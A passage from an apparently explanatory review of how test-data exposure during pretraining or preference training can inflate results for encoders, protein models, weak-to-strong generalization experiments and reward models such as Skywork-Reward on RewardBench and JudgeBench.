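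The stricter definition is particularly hard to apply to CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on web images and their captions. Users can classify a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of class names, and they call this zero-shot because they supply no labelled examples. But the captions probably mentioned most of the common test classes many times. CLIP also has no fixed list of training classes, so researchers can't choose test classes from outside such a list, as Xian and colleagues did with ImageNet-1K.

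CLIP's broad training data did not make it a strong detector on NINCO. The better of two CLIP models used without further training wrongly accepted 67.1% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 27.5% for the best detector in the study. Whether a class counts as "seen" because it appeared in some captions is therefore a poor guide to how well the encoder will handle it.

The looser definition works if future unfamiliar inputs will be about as common in the encoder's training data as the test inputs are. That may be a reasonable assumption for a wildlife camera, but it is risky for a detector meant to catch new kinds of harmful request. Researchers usually take their test categories from public lists of known harms, which an encoder's training data may cover well. A new kind of harm would be missing from both the lists and the training data. A team claiming that its detector catches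 new kinds of harm needs the stricter definition, or at least separate results for categories with and without known exposure during the encoder's training.

### Text encoders with known overlap

Safety researchers more often use text encoders. Frank and Afli (2026) provide a less direct test of these in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*. They used a language model to paraphrase, shorten, expand or translate the texts in existing benchmarks and measured how far each encoder's score fell. If an encoder's score depends on having been trained on the exact wording, it should fall further when the wording changes.

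Frank and Afli tested 11 encoders on 19 English datasets, which gives 209 encoder-dataset pairs. Using public records of the encoders' training data, they found known overlap in 33 pairs and none in 157. They couldn't tell from the records whether there was overlap in the other 19. Scores fell slightly less on average in the pairs with known overlap (8.35 points) than in those without it (8.84 points).

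This is evidence against a large effect from memorized wording, but it is a limited test for inflation. Frank and Afli point out that the records can't rule out undocumented exposure, so some of the 157 pairs may be exposed too. The two groups also contain different mixtures of encoders and datasets. Translation alone has a large effect, particularly on encoders built only for English, and leaving it out reduces the average drop over all pairs from 8.41 to 4.56 points.

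Paraphrasing a text also leaves its category unchanged. In the invented detector study, the encoder would probably still place a paraphrased harmful prompt near the other harmful prompts, so the detector would keep most of its unfair advantage. A small drop in performance after paraphrasing can therefore mean that the encoder generalizes well, or that it learned the test categories from labelled examples.

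### Protein models with controlled pretraining

Biologists have come closer to isolating the effect of overlap. A protein language model learns from amino acid sequences, typically by predicting hidden parts of each one. Researchers then use the model as an encoder for other tasks. According to *Greater than the Sum of Its Parts* (2025), they generally treat the pretraining sequences as separate from the test data, presumably because the sequences lack the labels used in the later task.

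Earlier work questioned this practice by changing the split. For the task of predicting the temperature at which proteins lose their shape, *Beware of Data Leakage from Protein LLM Pretraining* compares an ordinary split with one whose test proteins are unlike any in the pretraining data. Leakage distorted the measured performance by 11.1% on average. But, as with the new AWA1 split, the two test sets contain different items, which may differ in difficulty.

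*Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* (2026) avoids this problem by controlling the data from pretraining onward. It divides proteins into training, validation and test sets with no detectable evolutionary relationship between them, and uses these sets for both pretraining and the later task. It then varies how much the pretraining data overlaps with the test set, while keeping the model design, the amount of computation and the later training the same. This is close to comparing an encoder with an otherwise identical one that was not exposed to the test data.

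More overlap substantially increased the share of protein domains, or functional units, that the models found in the test set. Performance on the validation set and the usual measures of pretraining quality barely changed, so the extra test performance did not reflect a generally better model. The abstract does not include the size of the effect, and proteins differ from prompts in many ways, but the design addresses the main weakness of the ImageNet comparison.

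*Greater than the Sum of Its Parts* gave an existing protein model further training on labelled parts of proteins. It found no link between the improvement in predicting a protein's function and how often the relevant domain appeared in the added training data. It also repeated the training after removing proteins similar to any test protein. These checks cover only the added data, and the model's original pretraining data could still overlap with the test set.

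The 2026 experiment also shows a weakness in a common safeguard, which is to trust a high test score if the validation score looks normal. If the encoder was trained on the test items but not the validation items, the validation score will look normal even though the test score is too high. If it was trained on both, as in the invented detector study, both scores will be too high and will agree with each other.

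## Test text seen in pretraining without its labels

A web crawl can easily pick up the text of a test prompt without the label that says whether the prompt is harmful. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) searched C4, a filtered web crawl used for pretraining, for the test inputs of GLUE, a group of language tasks. C4 contained from under 2% to over 50% of the inputs, depending on the task. If exposure to inputs alone inflates scores, then scores are also inflated in many studies whose training and test data share no labelled examples.

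Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, count exposure as contamination only if it gives a signal about the correct label. They class training on unlabelled test inputs as transductive learning, an established technique that uses the test questions but not the answers. The makers of RAFT, a benchmark for classifiers with only 50 labelled training examples, encourage entrants to do this. Other researchers have criticized a competing result because its word vectors came partly from test text.

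### Test text compared with other text from the same source

Further pretraining on a task's unlabelled text usually improves a classifier, because the model adapts to the text's vocabulary and style. An experiment on whether test text gives an unfair advantage therefore has to compare pretraining on test text with pretraining on the same amount of other text from the same source. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) makes this comparison for 25 classification tasks, including spam and hate speech detection.

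For each task, Dubey drew three random sets: 50 or 100 labelled training texts, between 50 and 500 test texts, and as many extra texts, without labels, as test texts. One copy of a language model got further pretraining on the extra texts, a second got it on the test texts without their labels, and a third got none. Dubey then fine-tuned all three on the training texts and measured their accuracy on the test texts. Repeating this with new random draws 20 to 100 times per setting, for the small models BERT and GPT-2, produced 81,000 classifiers.

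Pretraining on the extra texts raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 points over the 16 combinations of model, training size and test size. Pretraining on the test texts instead of the extra texts changed accuracy by −0.39 to +0.48 points, with an average of 0.01. Accuracy was higher with the test texts on 12 tasks and lower on 13, always by less than one point.

Two further experiments had the same result. A second pass over the unlabelled text made GPT-2's classifiers worse, but by about the same amount whether it used extra texts or test texts. Mistral 7B, a larger model that classified texts from instructions alone, had no detectable gain specific to the test texts.

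The repeated draws were essential. Dubey calculated that, in one setting, using a single draw per task would have produced a significant bias estimate 47% of the time, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. A single comparison between an exposed and an unexposed model is therefore weak evidence either way.

The experiment doesn't cover every way of using a borrowed model. Dubey added the test text after the original pretraining and then adjusted all of the model's weights, whereas many safety studies leave the encoder fixed and train only a small classifier. The 4.4-point gain can also be misleading. An encoder trained on unlabelled text from a forum may do better on prompts from that forum than an encoder that wasn't, without being better elsewhere. This source overlap undermines a claim about prompts from other sources, even if exposure to the exact test prompts adds nothing.

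*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides weak evidence that seeing test text without its labels can raise a model's score. Jiang, Liu and colleagues pretrained small GPT-2 models from scratch, with and without the test inputs. On SST-2, a set of film review excerpts labelled positive or negative, adding the text alone raised accuracy from 48.3% to 54.9%, while adding both text and labels gave only 51.0%. But no model was trained on an equal amount of other review text, so the gain may come from familiarity with reviews. The scores are also close to chance, and all three are below the 55.8% that always answering "positive" would have scored on these examples.

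A larger experiment supports Dubey's result. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and added translation test sentences at various points in training. Adding each sentence together with its translation raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to a reference translation. Adding only the original sentences had small, inconsistent effects, and these were about the same on a later test the models had not seen.

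Kocyigit and colleagues also added the sentences and their translations to the training data as separate texts. This inflated scores more than adding the translations alone, but less than adding matched pairs. A team that finds its test prompts without labels in an encoder's training data should therefore check whether the labels are elsewhere in the data.

### Memorizing a label and using it

A model may memorize test labels in its training data without scoring any better. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, separated memorization from its effect on scores. They pretrained BERT on Wikipedia mixed with labelled examples from a classification task, including half of the test set, and then fine-tuned it on the task's training examples. They had split the test set at random, so the two halves should have been equally difficult.

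They measured memorization before fine-tuning by hiding the label at the end of each test example and having the model predict it. The memorization score is the accuracy on exposed examples minus the accuracy on unexposed ones. The exploitation score is the same difference on the actual task after fine-tuning. With 200 copies of each exposed example, memorization reached 60 points and exploitation reached almost 40.

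Memorization and exploitation did not always increase together. When Magar and Schwartz used 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, BERT still had a memorization score of 15 points, but exploitation fell below one. When they put the exposed examples early in pretraining, exploitation was higher than memorization. Testing whether a model can recall labels can therefore raise a false alarm or miss a real advantage. In the larger version of BERT, exploitation instead grew as they added Wikipedia text, reaching 2 to 4 points.

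These experiments used small models trained on many copies of the test data mixed with little other text. Later work used larger models and much longer training, which changes how much of the effect remains.

### How the effect fades and returns

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters and inserted benchmark questions with their answers into the training data between 4 and 144 times. When trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla, a model with 774 million parameters got 49.2% of held-out questions right and 64.8% of the questions inserted four times.

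Most recent models train for much longer than Chinchilla suggests, and longer training reduced the effect. For a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies of a question added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla length and nothing detectable at 15 times that length. When Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies early and then trained on fresh text for another five Chinchilla lengths, even 144 copies no longer made a measurable difference. The fresh text mattered, because the effect never disappeared when they kept repeating the same 100 million tokens.

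They also tested OLMo-7B, an open model. Training on four copies of each question raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. Completing 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain, although two of the four benchmarks still showed about 2 points of inflation.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, the direct contribution of an old training step is multiplied by (1 − γλ) at each later step. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. In experiments with the smallest model, the effect of contamination faded even faster. Bordt and colleagues estimate from the training settings that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They didn't test this estimate on the full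 training runs, and an early example can still affect a model indirectly by changing later training.

Magar and Schwartz found the most exploitation from test examples seen early in training and none from those seen late, while Kocyigit and colleagues found a larger final effect from late examples. Magar and Schwartz's runs were short, so the model had little time to forget early examples, and their learning rate fell steadily, so late examples barely changed the weights. In both newer studies, the effect was strongest when the copies were spread evenly through training, which is probably closest to what happens in a shuffled web crawl.

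*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the forgetting experiment and also found strong forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies remained statistically significant. The effect of the smallest number of copies also remained significant, but the effects of the numbers in between did not. The paper suggests that this odd pattern comes from differences between the groups of questions.

*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) casts more doubt on the idea that a faded effect is harmless. Kocyigit and Yildirim continued the pretraining of four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. Near the beginning, they added five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP, a set of programming problems. By the end, the exposed models did no better than versions that had not seen the questions. Both versions were then trained further on the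 benchmarks' official training questions, which contained no test items, and a gap of more than 2 points reappeared in nearly every case, with the largest about 4 points. The error bars do not include random variation between training runs, so the size of any single gap is uncertain.

The kind of further training also mattered. After ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions, the exposed models did better only on the exposed benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on related tests, which suggests that they had learned something more general. But the related mathematics test consists of edited GSM8K questions, so part of that gain may come from near copies.

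A team that borrows a base model usually trains it for a new task, much as Kocyigit and Yildirim did. If the team compares the model's scores on exposed and unexposed items before that training, it could conclude that the exposure no longer matters, even though the exposure will inflate the final result. These experiments all used labelled or answered test items. If unlabelled test text gives no particular advantage to begin with, as in Dubey's experiment, later training may have no advantage to restore, but none of these experiments tested this.

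### Pretraining leakage in weak-to-strong generalization

In alignment research, the problem with unlabeled text seen in pretraining extends beyond overlap with test items. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's imperfect labels to simulate people supervising a more capable AI system.

They report the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

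performance gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 70% when trained on the weak model's labels but would score 80% if trained on correct labels. The strong model has then recovered half of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model.

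Pretraining leakage could make this result too optimistic. One task uses simple science questions, and similar questions with good answers are common online. The weak labels may only have to elicit an ability that people have already demonstrated in GPT-4's training text. People can't write such demonstrations for abilities they lack.

This influence is hard to keep out, even in one of the paper's own methods. Before training a strong model to predict which chatbot responses people prefer, the researchers trained it on the text of the responses without the preferences. This increased the share of the gap recovered by about 10–20%. The preference labels did not leak, but the text itself may have demonstrated good answers, because the responses could come from people or stronger models. The paper suggests using only responses from weaker models in future work.

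To test whether weak-to-strong generalization can work without such demonstrations, the researchers had AlexNet label 40,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. The strong models were two versions of DINO, an image encoder that learns without class labels. The researchers kept each encoder fixed, trained a linear classifier on its vectors using AlexNet's labels, and tested the classifier on another 10,000 images.

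| Strong model | AlexNet's accuracy | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both classifiers beat AlexNet, so a strong model can outperform its supervisor without having learned from correct labels in pretraining. But this doesn't measure how much leakage inflated the results for GPT-4. Measuring that would require a similar language model pretrained without the human demonstrations. DINO's pretraining also used ImageNet's training images without their labels, so the model still saw many pictures of the same 1,000 kinds of object, carefully collected by people. And people are good at recognizing objects, so the experiment can't show whether weak labels would bring out an ability that people lack.

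### Is pretraining a confound or part of the method?

Recent theory suggests that removing pretraining altogether would be the wrong test. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents a model as a direction in d-dimensional space. The correct answer to each example depends on one true direction, which the weak supervisor's direction only roughly matches.

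A random starting direction in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to the true one. Their overlap is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000, where 1 means identical directions. A model that starts there learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels, if the task has no simple linear or quadratic pattern and the number of examples is proportional to d. Yao and colleagues treat pretraining as finding the direction in which the unlabelled data vary most. If that direction is close enough to the true one, training on weak labels moves the model closer until the supervisor's systematic errors stop further progress. In their simulations, the strong model beat its supervisor with a starting overlap of 0.7 but not with 0.1.

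They also tested 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from different points in pretraining. Models with about 1 billion parameters supplied the weak labels. The two tasks were to predict which responses people had judged more helpful and which responses an AI system had judged less harmful. Roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia did no better than the model that supplied their labels. Later versions improved and then levelled off.

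The best-performing versions were those in which a linear classifier could most easily separate good responses from bad ones. That correlation is less informative than it looks, because the strong models in this experiment were themselves linear classifiers on top of a fixed language model. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that other theoretical work finds weak-to-strong generalization without pretraining under particular assumptions, so pretraining isn't always necessary.

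*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses a different mathematical model and reaches a compatible conclusion: weak labels bring out a feature that the strong model already has from pretraining, and the strong model keeps its knowledge of other tasks. In both accounts, pretraining is part of how the method works. An unpretrained control is therefore not needed to support the claim that weak labels can bring out what a pretrained model has already learned.

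The claim about superhuman systems depends on what the pretraining data contained. In Yao and colleagues' theory, the true direction only has to stand out in the data, either because people demonstrated the task thousands of times or because the ability helps to predict ordinary text. Only the second reason could apply to an ability that no person has, so human demonstrations of the task are the only part of pretraining that confounds the claim.

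The experiment with saved versions can't separate the two, because a later version has had more of both. Pythia's training text is unlikely to contain the exact test items, since it dates from 2020 and the preference data from 2022, but it still includes plenty of human advice and argument about harm. A more direct test would pretrain two language models on equal amounts of text, one with demonstrations of a task removed and the other with comparable text on other subjects removed, and then train both on the same weak labels. If the model without the demonstrations recovered much less of its gap, the demonstrations would account for part of the success.

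## Reward models trained on the prompts that test them

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Training lowers −log P, where P is the model's estimated probability that the chosen response is the preferred one. This penalty is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response two points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores it two points lower, so pairs that the model gets wrong change its weights much more.

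*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes RewardBench, which has 2,985 items in the same format. Each prompt comes with two responses, one of which is better for a clear reason, such as working code against code with a bug. The reward model scores the responses separately and gets the item right if it scores the better one higher, so guessing gives 50%. Developers usually report the average score across four sections: Chat (358 prompts), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431).

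A training dataset can therefore have only prompts in common with RewardBench, or responses and labels too. In the best-documented case, researchers found matching prompts but did not compare the responses.

### How RewardBench prompts got into the Skywork data

In September 2024 the Chinese company Skywork AI released about 82,000 preference pairs and two reward models trained on them, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 and a 27-billion-parameter model built on Google's Gemma 2. By October the two models held first and seventh place on RewardBench. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report using only public data, with 73% of the pairs coming from Magpie. Magpie's makers give a chatbot an empty conversation template, and the chatbot fills in a request that a user might have made. The chatbot then writes five answers, and an older reward model called ArmoRM scores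 them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected response.

Nathan Lambert, posting as natolambert, reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* that many of these prompts were already in RewardBench. His script found 673 RewardBench prompts, or 23% of the benchmark, that shared at least seven consecutive words with a Skywork prompt. The Reasoning section had the most matches, with 530 of its 1,431 prompts (37%), compared with 9% to 10% in each of the other sections.

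The strongest matches are not coincidences, though a shared run of seven words can be a common phrase. The script scores each match by counting the shared runs of seven to 13 words. The top match, a prompt for a guessing game about the user's personality, scored 2,128, the score a single identical passage of 313 words would produce.

Most of the matching training prompts, about 5,000, came from Magpie Ultra, the part of Magpie that Llama 3.1 405B wrote. Lambert had not expected overlap in prompts written by a model. He thinks Meta probably trained Llama on some of them, and Llama then reproduced them when generating prompts. Meta need not have trained on RewardBench itself, because RewardBench takes some prompts from an older benchmark, LLMBar, whose makers had taken some of them from popular training sets such as Alpaca. Llama may have learned the prompts from those same sets.

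Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and released the result as version 0.2. They also ran the script on two other public preference datasets, Preference 700K and Nectar.

| Preference dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork v0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork v0.2 | 460 | 445 |

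The cleaning removed 92% of the matching training prompts but reduced the number of matched test prompts by only 32%. Counting every match, the overlap rate fell from 23% to 15%. A test prompt still counts as matched if even one training prompt shares a run of words with it, and Liu and colleagues left the matches in their other sources because they considered them probably benign. Comparing the two versions therefore shows the effect of different amounts of exposure, since both still overlap with the test prompts.

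### Why scores rose after cleaning

Liu and colleagues retrained both models on version 0.2, and both average scores rose. If exposure had inflated the original scores, the new ones should have been lower.

| Model and data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, v0.1 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 | 92.5 |
| 8B, v0.2 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 | 93.1 |
| 27B, v0.1 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 93.8 |
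| 27B, v0.2 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 | 94.3 |

Both models improved on Reasoning, which is the most informative section because it had by far the most matches. The 8B model lost 1.1 points on Chat, about four prompts, and the 27B model lost 1.5 points on Chat Hard, about seven prompts.

One likely reason is that the training data repeated RewardBench's prompts but not its responses. For a mathematics problem that appears in both, the Magpie Ultra data contain two answers by Llama 3.1 405B and ArmoRM's choice between them, while RewardBench asks the reward model to compare a correct reference answer with another model's faulty one. ArmoRM's choice doesn't directly reveal which RewardBench answer is right, though the Llama answer it preferred may have shown the correct solution. This would fit Dubey's finding that pretraining on test text without labels gives no particular advantage over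 pretraining on similar text.

Safety prompts are more vulnerable. RewardBench has 200 prompts that ask for dangerous or offensive material, and the right choice is always the refusal. A training pair that contains one of these prompts and marks a refusal as the better response reveals the correct label, even if the refusal is worded differently. Lambert's script matched 63 of the 200, but his counts don't show whether the matching training pairs favored refusals, and safety scores rose rather than fell after the cleaning.

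Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflict with those RewardBench measures. They found no obvious difference between the matched prompts and the rest, and left closer study of the responses for later work. Another of their experiments makes this explanation plausible. When they used several language models to filter the original data down to 66,000 pairs, the averages rose to 94.9 for the 8B model and 96.3 for the 27B model. If dropping weak pairs can add about 2.5 points, it could easily mask a one-point drop from no longer training on the matched prompts.

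The training procedure may also have changed. Liu and colleagues used a small validation set from the cleaned Magpie data to decide when to stop training the retrained models. They describe no such step for the original models, which were trained for two passes through the data. Stopping at a better time could account for half a point by itself. So could ordinary variation between training runs, since they report only one result per model.

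They also tried removing every matching pair from all sources, which is a better test because version 0.2 still matched 460 test prompts. They describe the results as virtually identical to those for version 0.2 but don't list the scores.

Other benchmarks don't settle the matter either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team, includes results for the original and retrained models on six newer benchmarks, among them RewardBench 2, a successor with new prompts. The 27B model's average rose from 66.6 to 67.4 after retraining on the cleaned data, while the 8B model's fell from 66.4 to 65.1. If the cleaned data were simply better, both should have improved. Most of the 8B model's loss came from RM-Bench, where its score dropped from 71.8 to 64.7. RM-Bench takes prompts from some of the same sources as RewardBench, so exposure could have raised the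 original model's score there too, but the 27B model lost only 0.9 points on that benchmark.

The Skywork case is therefore strong evidence that reward models were trained on test prompts, but it gives no sign that this inflated their scores, although several other changes could have hidden a modest increase. A fairer experiment would replace the matched pairs with unmatched ones of similar quality, keep the training procedure fixed and repeat each run several times.

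### Known problems with new answers

A more specialized reward model shows a similar pattern. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether a set of logical formulas faithfully translates a problem written in English. Their benchmark contains 950 candidate translations of 197 problems, and no problem identifier appears in both the training and test data.

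Comparing the problem statements, rather than only their identifiers, showed that 298 of the 950 candidates (31.4%) belonged to problems that were also in the training data under different identifiers. The model's ROC-AUC was 0.961 on the full benchmark and 0.955 on the 652 candidates without this overlap.

The difference may be so small because training on a problem doesn't show the model whether a new translation of it is faithful. It could still help, since the training data may have included a correct translation of the same problem. The 0.006 gap is also an imprecise measure of inflation. The remaining problems may be easier or harder, and a gap this small could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for a related classifier on the same 950 candidates runs from 0.932 to 0.981.

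The result supports the researchers' main claim, since even 0.955 is far above the 0.762 that the best competing reward model scored on the full benchmark. But elsewhere they still describe the training problems as strictly separate from all the test problems. Their own audit contradicts this, and a reader who saw only that description would have no reason to look for overlap.

### TruthfulQA questions and jailbreak prompts in training data

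Some makers of preference data include test questions on purpose. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts, gathered four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 rate the responses. To cover truthfulness, they included every question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions.

This exposure may be more serious than Skywork's. TruthfulQA comes with reference answers, and Cui and colleagues explain that these make it easier for GPT-4 to judge whether a response is as confident as it should be. GPT-4's ratings may therefore reflect the benchmark's answers. A reward model trained on those ratings could learn which answers TruthfulQA counts as correct, even though the responses are new.

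An experiment in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives some idea of the effect, although it trained a chatbot, not a reward model, on the preference data. The chatbot scored 56.6 for truthfulness before this training. Training on the 811 TruthfulQA prompts alone left it at 55.7. Training on any one of UltraFeedback's five other groups of prompts raised it to between 58.4 and 62.4, and a mixture of 60,908 prompts raised it to 69.3. The six groups total 63,966 prompts, so the mixture left out about 3,000, possibly including the TruthfulQA questions.

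Much of UltraFeedback's benefit for truthfulness evidently doesn't depend on exposure to TruthfulQA. The experiment is weaker evidence that the exposure is harmless, because training on only 811 prompts barely changed the chatbot on any measure. The same questions might matter more in longer training or after the chatbot has learned from the other prompts. A better test would compare chatbots trained on the full dataset with and without the TruthfulQA questions.

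Test prompts can also enter training data through ordinary users. Lambert points out that people type benchmark questions into chatbots, and developers later train on the conversations. Jailbreak prompts are especially likely to spread this way, because people share them online and try them out. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open chatbots, finds that the GPT-4 conversations in WildChat overlap with 9% of the prompts in JailbreakTrigger, a safety test. It advises developers to remove test prompts from real conversations before training on them, and names ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to share, as another likely source of overlap.

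WildChat's conversations have no preference labels, so a model trained on them learns at most how GPT-4 replied to a jailbreak. But makers of preference data often take prompts from real conversations and add ratings. UltraFeedback includes about 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT. Most prompts in HelpSteer2, one of the sources of the Skywork data, also come from ShareGPT.

### How reward models inherit overlap

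Much of the field uses the same few preference datasets. Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench were built, directly or indirectly, on the same base model or used very similar training data. The table shows where the known overlaps between training and test prompts spread.

| Preference data | Known overlap | Reward models trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | All TruthfulQA questions | UltraRM, and others through Preference 700K |
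| Preference 700K | 800 RewardBench prompts | FsfairX, ArmoRM, Skywork-Reward-V2 |
| Skywork v0.1 or v0.2 | 673 or 460 RewardBench prompts | Skywork-Reward, INF-ORM, GRM, Skywork-Reward-V2 |

Liu and colleagues started building the dataset for Skywork-Reward-V2 with version 0.2 of the Skywork data and soon added Preference 700K, which combines eight public datasets, including UltraFeedback. They don't specify which version of the Skywork data the makers of INF-ORM and GRM used. Lambert added a warning to the RewardBench leaderboard for models known to have trained on the original Skywork data, but a safety team that downloads one of these models directly won't see the warning.

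ArmoRM may also pass on the effects of exposure through its labels. It was trained on Preference 700K and then labeled the preferred response in all 59,539 of Skywork's Magpie pairs. If exposure made ArmoRM better at judging answers to RewardBench prompts, training on its labels could give the Skywork models some of that improvement. Removing matching prompts from the Skywork data would reduce this influence, but it wouldn't undo what ArmoRM had learned.

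Shared training data also makes it harder to check one reward model against another. If a team confirms a result with a second model from the same family, the two may agree because both were trained on the same test prompts. This is especially a problem when researchers use a reward model as the ground truth for an experiment.

The inheritance also matters when researchers use a reward model as an encoder. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep a reward model fixed and train a small classifier on its vectors, for example to predict whether a response is harmful. They take their harmlessness data from PKU-SafeRLHF and the data for their five other tasks from HelpSteer. Both are among the eight datasets in Preference 700K, so FsfairX may already have trained on the responses in these tests.

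FsfairX scored 83.2% on the simpler harmlessness test, 6.1 points above the ordinary Llama 3 chatbot. GPM, a reward model trained on Skywork's data, scored 90.9%, 10.5 points above its own Llama 3.1 baseline. Skywork's data do not include PKU-SafeRLHF, the source of the test, so a reward model can do well on this test without having trained on that dataset. This doesn't show how FsfairX would have done without it.

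### Datasets without an official test split

Even careful researchers can test a reward model on its own training data if the dataset has no official test split. OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), an openly available reward model, used four public datasets. One was OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, which has no official division into training and test data. The model's card explains that where a dataset had no validation split, OpenAssistant made one, using the same random seed for every dataset. (A random seed is a number that fixes how a program shuffles data.)

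A later team that wants to test this reward model on the WebGPT comparisons would have to recreate OpenAssistant's split with the same seed, dataset version and code. Cui and colleagues instead left out OpenAssistant's score when they tested several reward models on WebGPT, because that model's training had included the dataset.

Official splits don't prevent source overlap, and Cui and colleagues' results show how large the effect of that overlap can be. They trained one version of UltraRM on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three public preference datasets. They tested both on data from those three sources and on WebGPT, which neither had been trained on.

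| Test data | UltraFeedback alone | With three more datasets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 66.7 | 71.0 | +4.3 |
| OpenAI Summarization | 66.8 | 74.0 | +7.2 |
| Stanford SHP | 68.4 | 73.7 | +5.3 |
| WebGPT (not used in training) | 65.1 | 65.2 | +0.1 |

The extra data helped with comparisons from the same sources and hardly at all with WebGPT. A gain limited to those sources is fine if the claim is only about them, since annotators on different projects follow different instructions and a reward model has to learn them. But a team that tests only on familiar sources could conclude that the larger dataset improves the model by more than five points in general, when WebGPT, the one unfamiliar source, suggests almost no general improvement.

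### Removing an instruction from JudgeBench

Checking for overlap is harder when developers don't release a reward model's training data. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and selected 26 million. They also trained an experimental model on additional pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. This 8-billion-parameter model scored 97.8% on RewardBench and beat every earlier reward model they list on all seven benchmarks.

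Zhilin Wang found such large gains suspicious, but Skywork had not released the data, so he changed the test in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Wang, 2025). JudgeBench asks a model to pick the correct one of two answers to a difficult question, and its knowledge section has 154 items. The prompts end by telling the chatbot to repeat its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. Each response still gave its answer letter once, so the correct choice stayed the same.

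| Reward model | Original accuracy | After the deletion | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M pairs | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| Skywork v0.1, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| Skywork v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

Every model did worse, so exposure to JudgeBench probably doesn't explain all of the loss. The repeated letters make a response's final answer easy to find, and any reward model might use them. Skywork released its version 0.1 data in September 2024, probably before JudgeBench was public, yet the model trained on that data still lost 5.5 points.

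The experimental model lost about 21 of the 154 items, compared with seven to nine for each of the others. The best comparison is with the V2 model built on the same Llama base and trained on the 26 million selected pairs alone. The experimental model led it by 5.8 points on the original items and trailed it by 3.2 after the deletion. With only 154 items, these differences are imprecise, but they suggest that the additional training made the model depend more on JudgeBench's format.

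The test doesn't identify which data caused this. The additional pairs may have included JudgeBench items, other questions with the same instruction, or examples that taught the model to look for repeated letters. Wang also suggests that exposure could come from the Llama base model combined with the preference data. The Llama 3.1 8B version beats the Qwen3 8B version by 10.2 points on RM-Bench, even though both were trained on the same 26 million pairs and Qwen3 is the newer model. But Llama may simply be a better starting point for a reward model. Wang concludes only that the experimental model may have trained on benchmark data.

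Testing the experimental model on new questions of similar difficulty that use the five-letter instruction could narrow down the cause. If it did as well on these as on JudgeBench's own questions, it would probably have learned the format. If it did much worse, exposure to JudgeBench's questions would be the more likely explanation.

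## Guard models tested on prompts they were trained on

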